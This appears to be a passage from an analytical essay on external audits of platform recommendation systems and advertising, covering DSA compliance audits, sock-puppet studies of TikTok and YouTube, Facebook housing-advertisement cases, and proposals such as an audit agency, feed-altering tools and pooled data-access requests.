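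Liability doesn't reliably make auditors stricter either. A firm that approves a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could face legal claims, but it can avoid that risk by giving no opinion. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing systemic risks, protecting minors and giving researchers public data. EY said that the Commission might hold evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that the DSA contains no such exception and that EY itself said Meta had cooperated fully. The possibility of missing evidence seems to justify attaching a warning to an opinion rather than withholding one, because these are the duties on which a second view would be most useful.

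Some academics had expected trouble of this kind. CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia, warned the Commission that a few audit firms could end up setting the standards, and that these might be low. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked who would audit the auditors in a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*. (Both groups do audits themselves, so they have an interest in the answer.)

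### What six TikTok accounts found

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. No auditor gave a negative opinion on this duty in 2024, according to KPMG. In December 2025, researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia used sock puppets to test TikTok's compliance, and they describe the results in *The DSA's Blind Spot*.

The researchers created four pairs of accounts that appeared to be in Germany. In each pair, one user was 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest. For a day, each account searched for videos on its topic, watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Both accounts then scrolled through their feeds at the same time for an hour a day over ten days, and kept reacting to matching videos in the same way. The researchers dropped the pair interested in politics because their software couldn't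 label its videos reliably. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which the software classified 1,346 as advertising.

The researchers distinguished advertisements that a company pays TikTok to show from other promotional videos, such as an influencer recommending a skin cream for a fee. The DSA's definition of advertising covers only the first kind. They measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests. For the girl interested in beauty, 136 of the 148 other promotional videos (92%) were about beauty. For the two other minors the figure was 5.6%, so the profiling effect was 86 percentage points.

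| Interest | Paid to TikTok, minor | Paid to TikTok, adult | Other promotion, minor | Other promotion, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 (−24) | 2 of 6 (+16) | 136 of 148 (+86) | 154 of 240 (+60) |
| Fitness | None shown | 58 of 301 (+10) | 40 of 45 (+84) | 214 of 233 (+67) |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 (+33) | 49 of 208 (+14) | 41 of 44 (+93) | 82 of 93 (+87) |

*Advertisements that matched the account's interest, out of all those of that kind, with the profiling effect in percentage points.*

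TikTok showed the three minors only 28 advertisements that companies had paid it to show, compared with 515 for the adults. The gaming result for minors rests on seven advertisements, so the researchers reasonably conclude only that TikTok appears to comply with the ban. But the minors also saw 237 other promotional videos, 217 of which matched their interests. Only 14 of the 237 were labelled as promotional.

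The paper says that this profiling was five to eight times as strong as in adults' formal advertising, but that comparison mixes two kinds of advertising. For the same kind of promotional video, the effect was 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults, a much smaller difference. The accounts had also, in effect, asked for these topics by liking every matching video. In a feed full of beauty videos, most promotions will be about beauty even if TikTok treats them like any other video. To show that TikTok targets promotions in particular, the researchers would have to compare them with the ordinary videos in the same feed.

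The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, and the software classified each video from three still images. Its labels for the type of advertising matched those of the human labellers in about 90% of a sample of 113 videos. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't undermine the main finding, because nearly all the advertising shown to the minors' accounts was of a kind the ban doesn't cover.

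A compliance audit could easily miss this. Another article of the DSA requires platforms to give creators a way to declare promotional videos. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares reports on eight platforms popular with influencers and finds that the auditors passed all of them, although their tests were uneven. TikTok does offer the function, so an auditor who checks only that it exists will approve it. A test of the feed was needed to find how seldom creators used it. KPMG could have raised the matter in the part of its 2024 audit on risks to minors, but it gave no conclusion there because of the Commission's investigation.

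Six test accounts could not replace KPMG, though, because they can't show whether TikTok answers complaints on time or whether it has a risk assessment. In the 2025 audit reports, 43% of services failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content. Auditors could establish this because they had access to internal records. *Beyond the Checkbox* therefore proposes adding behavioural tests to the yearly audit and keeping the rest of it.

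### Would an independent agency do better?

Several reforms would weaken the link between platform and auditor, and an independent audit agency could combine them.

The mildest option is accreditation, in which a public body decides who may audit and inspects their work. The United States created such a body for financial auditors in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An accrediting body could require tests on live feeds and stop auditors from leaving interpretation to the client. The *Position Statement* from interface, a Berlin think tank, suggests that each report refer to the previous audit's results, which the body could also require. Under that rule, BDO would have had to address what FTI had found at X. But EY and KPMG would presumably qualify easily, and their clients would still pay them.

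Having a regulator assign the auditors would change that, and experimental evidence from another field supports this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and measured some of the emissions again. They later added bonuses for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

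The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than "reasonable" protection of minors. Behavioural tests could partly solve this problem, because a second team can repeat them. In Britain, Ofcom can already appoint an expert to report on a platform and make the platform pay, which is a limited form of assignment.

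A levy would make platforms fund audits without letting them choose their auditors. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it didn't reject the fee itself. Because of the income cap, a platform that reports a loss pays nothing, so a levy based on the number of users would be more reliable.

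Hacohen would give users a larger role, because they can provide evidence without going through the platform. In user-assisted audits, users supply data to researchers, as the volunteers with browser plugins did. In user-driven audits, they start the investigation themselves, as in 2020, when Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces and posted their own tests. Users can spot problems that no auditor has thought of, but they can't easily tell a pattern from a coincidence, and an organised group could flood an agency with complaints about its opponents. Letting users propose what to test would therefore make more sense than letting them decide the result.

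Cost is probably the weakest objection to an agency. Mosnar's team needed about nine person-months to repeat two audits of TikTok. If every behavioural audit took that long, testing 25 services four times a year would require 75 full-time staff. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, so the existing cap would allow a fee of around $50 million on it alone. The agency might have more trouble finding 75 people with the right skills than paying them.

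An agency could also be captured by the platforms it audits. Its staff might hope for jobs there, or come to rely on the platforms' explanations of their own data. Assigning staff to audits at random and limiting moves between the agency and the platforms would help. Publishing the methods and past test questions would also help, because outsiders could then repeat the audits and notice if the agency was too lenient with a platform.

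The most serious objection to a public auditing agency is that it would give the state influence over speech. An agency that decides to test feeds for "disinformation" pressures platforms to remove it, even without ordering them to. ECAT is already part of the institution that imposes the fines, and American officials have treated even private research on platforms as censorship. Supporters can reply that the DSA gives regulators this influence anyway, and that an agency without the power to fine would at least separate measurement from punishment. The law could also limit the agency to measuring what platforms show and whether they keep their promises, and require it to run every political test for both sides, as Ibrahim's team did with Democratic and Republican accounts.

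Those limits would reduce the danger, but a government could still appoint loyal managers or cut the budget. The agency therefore shouldn't be the only auditor, and the others shouldn't all depend on public money. The EU's recovery fund partly funded the Kempelen Institute's TikTok audit, for example, so a political decision in Brussels or Bratislava could threaten that kind of work too.

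## Do platforms change after they are audited?

Platforms sometimes change after an outside audit, but it is usually hard to tell whether the audit caused the change. Companies update their software constantly, and a damning audit tends to coincide with lawsuits, news stories and official investigations. Sometimes the dates rule out an audit as the cause. YouTube, for example, announced its 2019 change to recommendations of borderline videos seven months before Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published their study.

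The best evidence that an audit changed a platform comes from repeating the original test and comparing the results with those of companies that nobody had audited. Failing that, it helps if a court, a regulator or the company itself names the audit as a reason for the change. The table grades the main cases on that basis.

| Audited system | What happened afterwards | Credit due to outside audits |
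|---|---|---|
| Face analysis by IBM, Microsoft and Face++ | All three released more accurate versions within seven months | Strong |
| Facebook's targeting options for housing advertisements | Facebook removed several of them to settle lawsuits | Strong, but publicity alone had failed |
| Facebook's delivery of housing advertisements | Meta built a system to even out the audience | Partial |
| TikTok's recommendations on mental health | The Commission issued a preliminary finding | Possible, but undocumented |
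| Political posts in Romanian feeds | No known change | None shown |

### Face analysis

The clearest case comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, rather than from a feed or a search engine. In the Gender Shades study, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on pictures of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies the results two months before naming them in public.

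*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen from 34.4 to 16.7 percentage points at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. The companies had never received the test photographs, so they couldn't simply have tuned their software to them. IBM took 66 days after getting the results to release its new version, and the other two took about 190.

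The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misjudged the gender of 31% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos' software 23%. These error rates make it less likely that the whole industry was improving at the same pace regardless of the audit. But nobody had tested those two products in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start.

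*Saving Face* (2020) found the same pattern. The gap in gender classification was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, which auditors had also publicly named by then, but 19.1 points at Clarifai, another vendor. Amazon had disputed the earlier audit, so a company that publicly disputes an audit may still make changes. However, large gaps remained on other tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may only have an incentive to fix the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them.

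Naming the companies probably helped. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, finds that academic audits tend to bring the most visible changes when auditors publicly call out their targets and journalists, activists or regulators take up the results. But researchers are more likely to check for changes after a famous audit, so lesser-known audits may have had effects that nobody measured.

Face analysis is also much easier to retest than a feed, because vendors release numbered versions and an auditor can run the same photographs through the old and new versions.

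### Facebook's housing advertisements

Facebook's history is longer, and lawsuits brought change there after publicity had failed to. In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought an advertisement in Facebook's housing category and excluded Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from its audience. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although US law forbids racial discrimination in housing advertisements. The company promised to detect and block such advertisements. In November 2017, ProPublica bought dozens more, excluding groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved every one.

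The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, then submitted test advertisements of its own and sued Facebook in 2018. In March 2019, Facebook settled that lawsuit and several others, and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. Outside tests contributed much to this change because the plaintiffs relied on them as evidence.

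Removing those options couldn't solve the whole problem, because an advertiser decides who may see an advertisement, but Facebook's algorithm determines which of those people do. In April 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapieżyński and colleagues reported on job advertisements they had bought with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed lumber jobs to an audience 90% male and supermarket cashier jobs to one 85% female.

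The US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination, including in how it delivered advertisements, a few days before that paper appeared, so the paper didn't start the government's case. It did give the public the first good measurements. In June 2022, Meta settled with the Justice Department, agreeing to pay a $115,054 penalty and change the algorithm. Its new system compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts further delivery to bring the two groups closer together. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference between the groups to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. A reviewer approved by both sides checked the figures.

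That promise is unusually precise, and outsiders could test it by buying advertisements, as Basileal Imana and colleagues did for a 2025 paper. They found that the system reduced the differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because its only measure was the balance of the audience. If an advertisement reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta could balance the audience by showing it to 200 fewer men, without showing it to any additional women.

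The settlement also didn't cover education advertisements. In a 2024 study, Imana and colleagues found that Meta's algorithm still showed for-profit colleges' advertisements disproportionately to Black users.

### Repeat tests by newsrooms and campaign groups

In January 2021, the newsroom The Markup reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. Facebook blamed technical problems and repeated the promise. In June, The Markup checked data from its Citizen Browser panel again and still found such recommendations.

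The campaign group Global Witness has also repeated its tests of election advertisements, but it used different advertisements each time, so the results don't establish a trend for either TikTok or YouTube. In 2022, TikTok approved about 90% of the ones with false claims about US elections. In 2024, it approved four out of eight. YouTube stopped all of them in 2022 and at first approved half in 2024, though it demanded identification before running any.

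Amnesty International's tests of TikTok are the most detailed of these repeats. For its report *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), researchers set up accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. Forty accounts were automated and others were run by hand, according to AI Forensics' *TikTok's Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023). In the Philippines, a video about mental health appeared within 67 seconds. Within 12 minutes, more than half of the recommendations were about anxiety, depression or self-harm.

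Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a second round of tests in France. A researcher ran three accounts by hand, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly all the videos in the three feeds were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours of use, every account had been shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

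The team then copied the viewing history of one of these accounts to automated accounts, and collected 402 recommendations for each of five versions of that history. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Amnesty describes this as TikTok multiplying the sad content, but the 4.9% is a share of all the videos in the history, including skipped ones, so sad videos made up a much larger share of what the account had shown interest in. A more informative comparison is with automated accounts that had watched only harmless videos, which received fewer sad recommendations.

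The two rounds show that the problem still existed in 2025, but not whether it had become better or worse, because Amnesty changed both the country and the method. When Amnesty asked TikTok in March 2025 what had changed since the first report, the company listed measures that had mostly existed before that report.

### From test accounts to the finding on "rabbit holes"

The European Commission opened its DSA case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, three months after Amnesty's first report, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report led to the case. The Commission's announcement, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act* (2024), lists TikTok's own risk assessment and its answers to formal questions among the grounds for the decision, and doesn't mention Amnesty there.

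On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. The announcement doesn't cite any outside audit.

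Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They also ran their own tests and kept the methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. One official said the testing hadn't required access to the exact algorithm, which suggests that at least some of the testing resembled what outside auditors do.

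Amnesty had asked the Commission to use its 2025 results, but the public documents don't show whether the Commission did. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) says only that the Commission's finding "closely echoes" Amnesty's research. The evidence shows at most that campaigners found the problem first and the Commission later reached a similar conclusion with better access. The campaigners may well have influenced the Commission's choice of target.

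According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission considers the existing controls ineffective, partly because viewing time can outweigh a tap on "not interested".

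TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and points to its record of giving users control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

TikTok's published evidence that its safeguards work is weak. The main safeguard is "dispersion", which is supposed to prevent the feed from showing a series of similar videos that are individually acceptable. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that in its 2025 risk report, TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works.

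The company may have much better data. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

But outsiders could check whether TikTok obeys an order to ignore viewing time. Amnesty's automated accounts showed interest only by how long they watched each video. If TikTok stopped using that signal, new accounts with the same viewing histories as Amnesty's should receive no more sad videos than accounts that had watched harmless videos. Running this test now and again after any change would give the clean before-and-after comparison that Amnesty's two rounds lack.

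For now there is little change to measure. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the TikTok case still has no final decision with consequences for the platform, and that the Commission could have ordered interim measures. It also criticises the Commission for not saying what the regular tests of the algorithm should look like, and suggests an independent audit. The Commission has been investigating similar effects on Instagram since May 2024 without publishing a finding. The Commission can get results eventually, as when X promised researchers better access to public data after a fine. Officials told journalists that the TikTok case directly inspired a provision of the planned KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

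### The Romanian elections

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, before the audit took place. It cited manipulation of digital technologies and the disproportionate exposure of one candidate, and acted after the president had declassified intelligence reports. Later that month, the Commission opened a separate case against TikTok. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers manipulation of the recommender system and political advertising. The Commission cited the intelligence reports and unnamed third-party reports, so outside research may have contributed.

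The digital rights group ApTI audited Facebook, Instagram and TikTok during the repeat election in 2025 and describes the results in EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026). It used four new accounts on factory-reset phones with location and Wi-Fi switched off. Three accounts posed as adults and followed only the candidates' official pages, while the fourth posed as a minor and followed only educational and gaming content. None liked or shared anything.

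The adults' feeds contained about as many political posts from personal accounts they didn't follow as from the candidates. Political content didn't decrease during the legal silence period, when campaigning is banned, and its share rose for some accounts. On TikTok, 80% of the posts shown to the minor during that period had a political message.

ApTI concludes that the algorithms overrode users' explicit preferences. This seems too strong for the adult accounts, because it is reasonable for a recommender to suggest more politics to someone who follows only politicians. The result for the minor is more worrying, since that account had shown no interest in politics. But it is only one account, and people probably post far more about politics just before a vote. The silence rules also ban campaigning, not all political posts, so the share of political posts doesn't show how many were illegal.

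There is no sign that the audit changed anything. ApTI wrote in February 2026 that the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok had not dealt with elections, and the November finding is about mental health. If the Commission rules on the election case, outsiders will need to see which evidence it used before they can credit ApTI or anyone else.

### Narrow repairs and lost access

An audit can also make a platform harder to examine. For example, after Meta deleted the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find, an auditor who repeated the same searches would have recorded a large improvement.

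Ordinary users have even less leverage than auditors. Business owners have long accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews with its filter. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) reports that nearly 700 lawsuits tried to force Yelp to change the filter, and none succeeded.

Some companies respond to criticism by removing the tool that made it possible. The closure of CrowdTangle may be one example, and TikTok is a clearer one. In December 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute counted hashtags with a TikTok tool for advertisers and reported that topics sensitive to the Chinese government were much rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. Within weeks, TikTok removed the tool's hashtag search and said that people had misused it to draw inaccurate conclusions.

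TikTok's objection to the study had some merit, because Instagram is several years older and posts on topics such as Tibet or the Hong Kong protests had more time to accumulate there. Researchers could have corrected for this by comparing only recent posts or newer topics, but without the search function they could no longer use the tool to check the original claim.

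## Do outside audits move power from platforms to their users?

A company can fix every problem an audit finds and still be just as free to decide what people see next. Whether users gain anything more lasting than those fixes depends on what kind of power the company has over them.

In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) distinguish two kinds of platform power. Information power is control over which options people see and in what order. Intermediation power comes from standing between two groups when one needs the platform to reach the other. A newspaper's list of recommended hotels has some information power, because readers notice the hotels at the top, but a hotel can find guests without the list. A booking site that most travellers use has both kinds, because it steers travellers and a hotel on the ninth page of its results loses much of its business. Franck and Peitz call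 this overlap recommendation power.

It is hard to check from outside what a ranking is for, because the same ranking can serve many purposes. Franck and Peitz list 15 objectives other than giving independent advice, including selling advertisements, promoting the platform's own products, keeping people on the site and influencing their politics. A traveller can't tell whether the top hotel suits her best or pays the highest commission. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) model a monopolist that makes personalised recommendations, and work out when it will recommend purchases that make people worse off overall.

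Power has shifted to users if they can change what they see, or make the company change it, without relying on its goodwill. An audit might help by telling users what the platform does, giving regulators and courts evidence, helping people choose another service, or leading to tools that let people alter their own feeds.

### What Kyrgyz parents wanted to know

People who don't know how a feed treats them can't adjust to it or complain about it. But an audit helps them only if it answers a question they have, reaches them, and points to something they can do. Most audits start from researchers' questions, and most examine the United States or Western Europe.

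A recent audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan started from parents' worries that their children were losing the Kyrgyz language. Russian was a required school subject there in Soviet times and is still an official language. In an earlier study, members of the research team had spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek. They saw the children watch 74 YouTube videos, 70 of them in Russian. Parents blamed YouTube but didn't know whether it was steering the children toward Russian or how to stop it. When one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children switched to videos in English.

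For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), Escher, Yrysov and colleagues worked out their research questions by talking with these families and with Kyrgyz colleagues. They then ran sock puppets from inside the country. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

New accounts in Bishkek received about as many Kyrgyz as Russian videos on the homepage. The mix was nearly the same in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, so YouTube didn't seem to adapt to the local language.

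The search results fit the parents' fears better. The team ran 59 popular searches on children's topics and 85 on adults' topics, each in both languages. The children's topics brought up more Russian videos and far fewer Kyrgyz ones than the adults' topics did. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as TikTok and Minecraft, brought up mostly Russian videos.

The researchers also had sock puppets watch ten videos of one kind and then browse for eight steps, choosing at random among the recommendations or going back to the homepage. Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos at first got more recommendations in Kyrgyz than of any other kind, but by the eighth step both English and wordless videos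 outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

So the parents were right that YouTube treats children's interests differently. The evidence that it pushes Russian on children who prefer Kyrgyz is weaker, since Russian wasn't among the languages that overtook Kyrgyz in that test. Escher and colleagues accept that they can't identify why any of this happens. YouTube hadn't run out of material, since two of the Kyrgyz channels alone have more than 1,300 hours of children's videos. The recommender may be copying what local children already watch, as 71% of the popular children's searches were originally in Russian.

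They did find things that families can do. When a sock puppet first watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, as if a parent had handed over a phone, and then ten Kyrgyz children's videos, it was recommended more videos in Kyrgyz than in Russian or English throughout. A Kyrgyz-speaking parent's history also increased the number of Kyrgyz recommendations when the child watched Russian videos. Translating a child's search into Kyrgyz before typing it helped too. No real family has tested these methods, and the shared accounts had a longer viewing history than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

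This helps the parents, who had been guessing, but only a little. A family that shares a phone is still working around YouTube's choices. The researchers suggest that YouTube let people filter recommendations by language, which would be simpler and probably more reliable, but the parents can't make YouTube do it.

The local knowledge mattered. When the team tried to repeat the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, they expected YouTube to favour French. Instead, it mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and they couldn't interpret this without knowing what Algerians were worried about.

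### Evidence for regulators and courts

A company can ignore its users more easily than a court order. An audit can help bring about such an order only if the law forbids what the auditors found and somebody with enough money or authority pursues the case. The case over Facebook's housing advertisements met both conditions, and outside tests contributed to binding changes. The Kyrgyz audit probably doesn't meet the first condition, because YouTube is free to recommend English cartoons.

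American courts have become more open to claims about how platforms work. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child's mental health with allegedly addictive features. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general continue a similar lawsuit against Meta (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, 2026). Meta's defence was Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. In August, Judge Nguyen dismissed Meta's appeals in another group of cases because a company that loses on this defence can't appeal immediately (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026).

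The Massachusetts and Ninth Circuit rulings were about legal defences rather than evidence, so they don't show that audits help plaintiffs win. But they make such cases more likely to reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents. An audit could then help show that a feature described in those documents still works the same way. It would be much less useful for proving that the feature harmed a particular child, because the child may have used the app very differently from a test account.

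These cases may benefit users a great deal by protecting them, but they don't give users control. The court or the regulator decides what the platform must change, and most users have no part in that decision.

### Leaving for another search engine

Audits could also work like product tests in a consumer magazine. If people can compare services and switch easily, companies have to offer what people want. Users can switch search engines in a few seconds, but leaving a social network means leaving behind friends or customers, which audits can't change. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, gives their users a right to take their data elsewhere, but old posts are of little use on a new service if the people who read them stay on the old one.

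On "alt-tech" sites, which are popular with people banned from mainstream platforms, users already compare search engines to choose the one that returns the content they want. Williams and Carley (2025), in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, call these comparisons "cause-advancing audits". They collected 1,218 comments that compared at least three search engines, posted on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board between January 2018 and July 2024.

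Some users searched for a specific page, such as a banned manifesto, and checked which engines could find it. Others searched for phrases like "Pfizer vaccine" and counted the results that agreed with them, treating links to fact-checkers as a sign of a bad engine. Some searched for images of "American inventors" and recommended the engine that showed the fewest non-white people. Many commenters ran no test and either insulted an engine, often in antisemitic terms, or gave no reason for their preference.

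| Search engine | Comments ranking it best | Comments ranking it worst |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | 322 | 213 |
| DuckDuckGo | 259 | 324 |
| Bing | 171 | 235 |
| Google | 139 | 298 |

These are counts of comments rather than people, and reposts can inflate them. One thread that promoted alternatives to Google appeared 45 times in March 2020. A language model extracted the rankings, and its choices of the best engine agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators. Williams and Carley didn't measure whether anyone who read the comments switched search engines.

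Escher's team and the 4chan users both started from what a particular group wanted to see, not from a general idea of a fair ranking. Williams and Carley point out that academic audits rest on values too. The important difference is that the Kyrgyz audit could have proved the parents wrong, and it found no tilt towards Russian on the homepages of new accounts in Bishkek. A 4chan user who counts every fact-check as manipulation can't find out from his test that he is wrong.

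The 4chan users have more power than the Kyrgyz parents in the sense that they are better able to get the results they want, but they have only exchanged one company's ranking for another's. In 2024, an investment fund with close ties to the Kremlin bought Yandex, and earlier studies had found that the engine amplified Russian propaganda. People who choose a search engine because its results match their views are unlikely to notice when those results are misleading.

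### Tools that change the feed

If users could install software that reorders or empties their feeds, they could change what they see without persuading the platform or leaving it. Piccardi's experiment on X showed that such software is technically possible, but its maker also has to be able to bear the legal risk.

In 2021 Facebook sent a threatening letter to Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser plugin, Unfollow Everything, let people unfollow all their friends, groups and pages at once. This effectively emptied their news feeds, but they kept their friends and could still visit their pages. Barclay withdrew the tool to avoid being sued.

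Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version and sued Meta first, in May 2024. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the tool would also let users donate data for a study of how more control over the feed affects their behaviour and well-being. Zuckerman relied on a little-used provision of Section 230 that protects the makers of tools for filtering content. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which two other civil liberties groups joined, argues that Congress meant the provision to cover exactly such tools. In case the court rejected his argument under Section 230, Zuckerman also asked it to rule that the tool broke neither Meta's terms nor the computer crime laws.

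Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding any of this. The Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet* explains that the court wanted Zuckerman to write the software first. Zuckerman may sue again, but the Institute lists the case as concluded. It seems reasonable for a judge to want to see a tool before ruling on it, but a developer now has to build the whole tool without knowing whether it is legal, and few people will do that for a free plugin.

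Even a victory might not protect every tool. The clause protects ways to restrict access to material, which fits a plugin that empties a feed. It less clearly covers a plugin that moves some posts up, as a Kyrgyz-language plugin for YouTube might. In phone apps, such tools would work only if platforms allowed them or a law required platforms to do so.

These tools give users the most direct control, but someone still has to write the new ranking. Most people would probably keep the default settings, so the tool's developer would decide much of what they see. If several tools competed, people could at least drop a bad one without losing their friends on the platform.

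### Pooling data and withholding it

Users have almost no bargaining power individually but may gain some by acting together. In Europe, they can do this by using their right to a copy of their personal data. Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) studied what happened when people asked organisations for their data. Many organisations didn't comply fully, and the participants learned little from the answers about how their own data were used. But they found that comparing the answers helped them judge whether a reply was adequate and whether the practices it revealed were lawful.

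Suppose YouTube tells a video maker that it has limited the advertising on one of her videos. From that one case, she can't tell whether the decision was reasonable or a mistake. If 300 video makers compare the notices they received and find that those who cover one topic have their advertising limited three times as often as the rest, they have a pattern to challenge. They would still have to rule out other explanations, such as more swearing in videos on that topic.

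Mahieu argues that two older theories of data protection best justify this use of the right of access. In one, access is a form of due process that lets people find errors and bias in decisions about them. In the other, from the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, access is a way to reverse power by letting people watch those who watch them. *The Collective Use of Access Rights*, a lecture description, adds that for Rodotà the right reaches its full potential only if people can use it collectively.

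*Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* (Mahieu and Ausloos, 2020) lists about 30 cases in which campaigners, journalists or individuals used the right of access for collective goals. In some, gig workers sought better conditions or video makers challenged YouTube's recommendations and advertising decisions. The cases show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. Compliance was still very low, and almost 40% of the complaints that the British data protection authority had received in a year were about access requests. Ausloos and Veale describe research with data rights as still in its infancy.

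The right may soon become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse their data rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". In Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), René Mahieu points out that this wording could simply forbid abuse, which the law already does, or it could treat any purpose other than data protection as abuse. Under the second reading, Uber could have refused the drivers who collectively used their data to prove unlawful labour practices. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the change would weaken individual and collective oversight.

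Companies do have a legitimate complaint about some requests for personal data. One man subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. In his case, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) held that a company may refuse a request made only to claim compensation afterwards. eh.at's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, a law firm's note, stresses that this applies only in exceptional circumstances and that people can claim damages if a company violates their right of access. The ruling deals with the worst abuse and seems to leave room for pooled requests meant to find out what a company does, so it weakens the case for a broader restriction.

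The proposal isn't law yet. The member states agreed on their position on the whole package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate.

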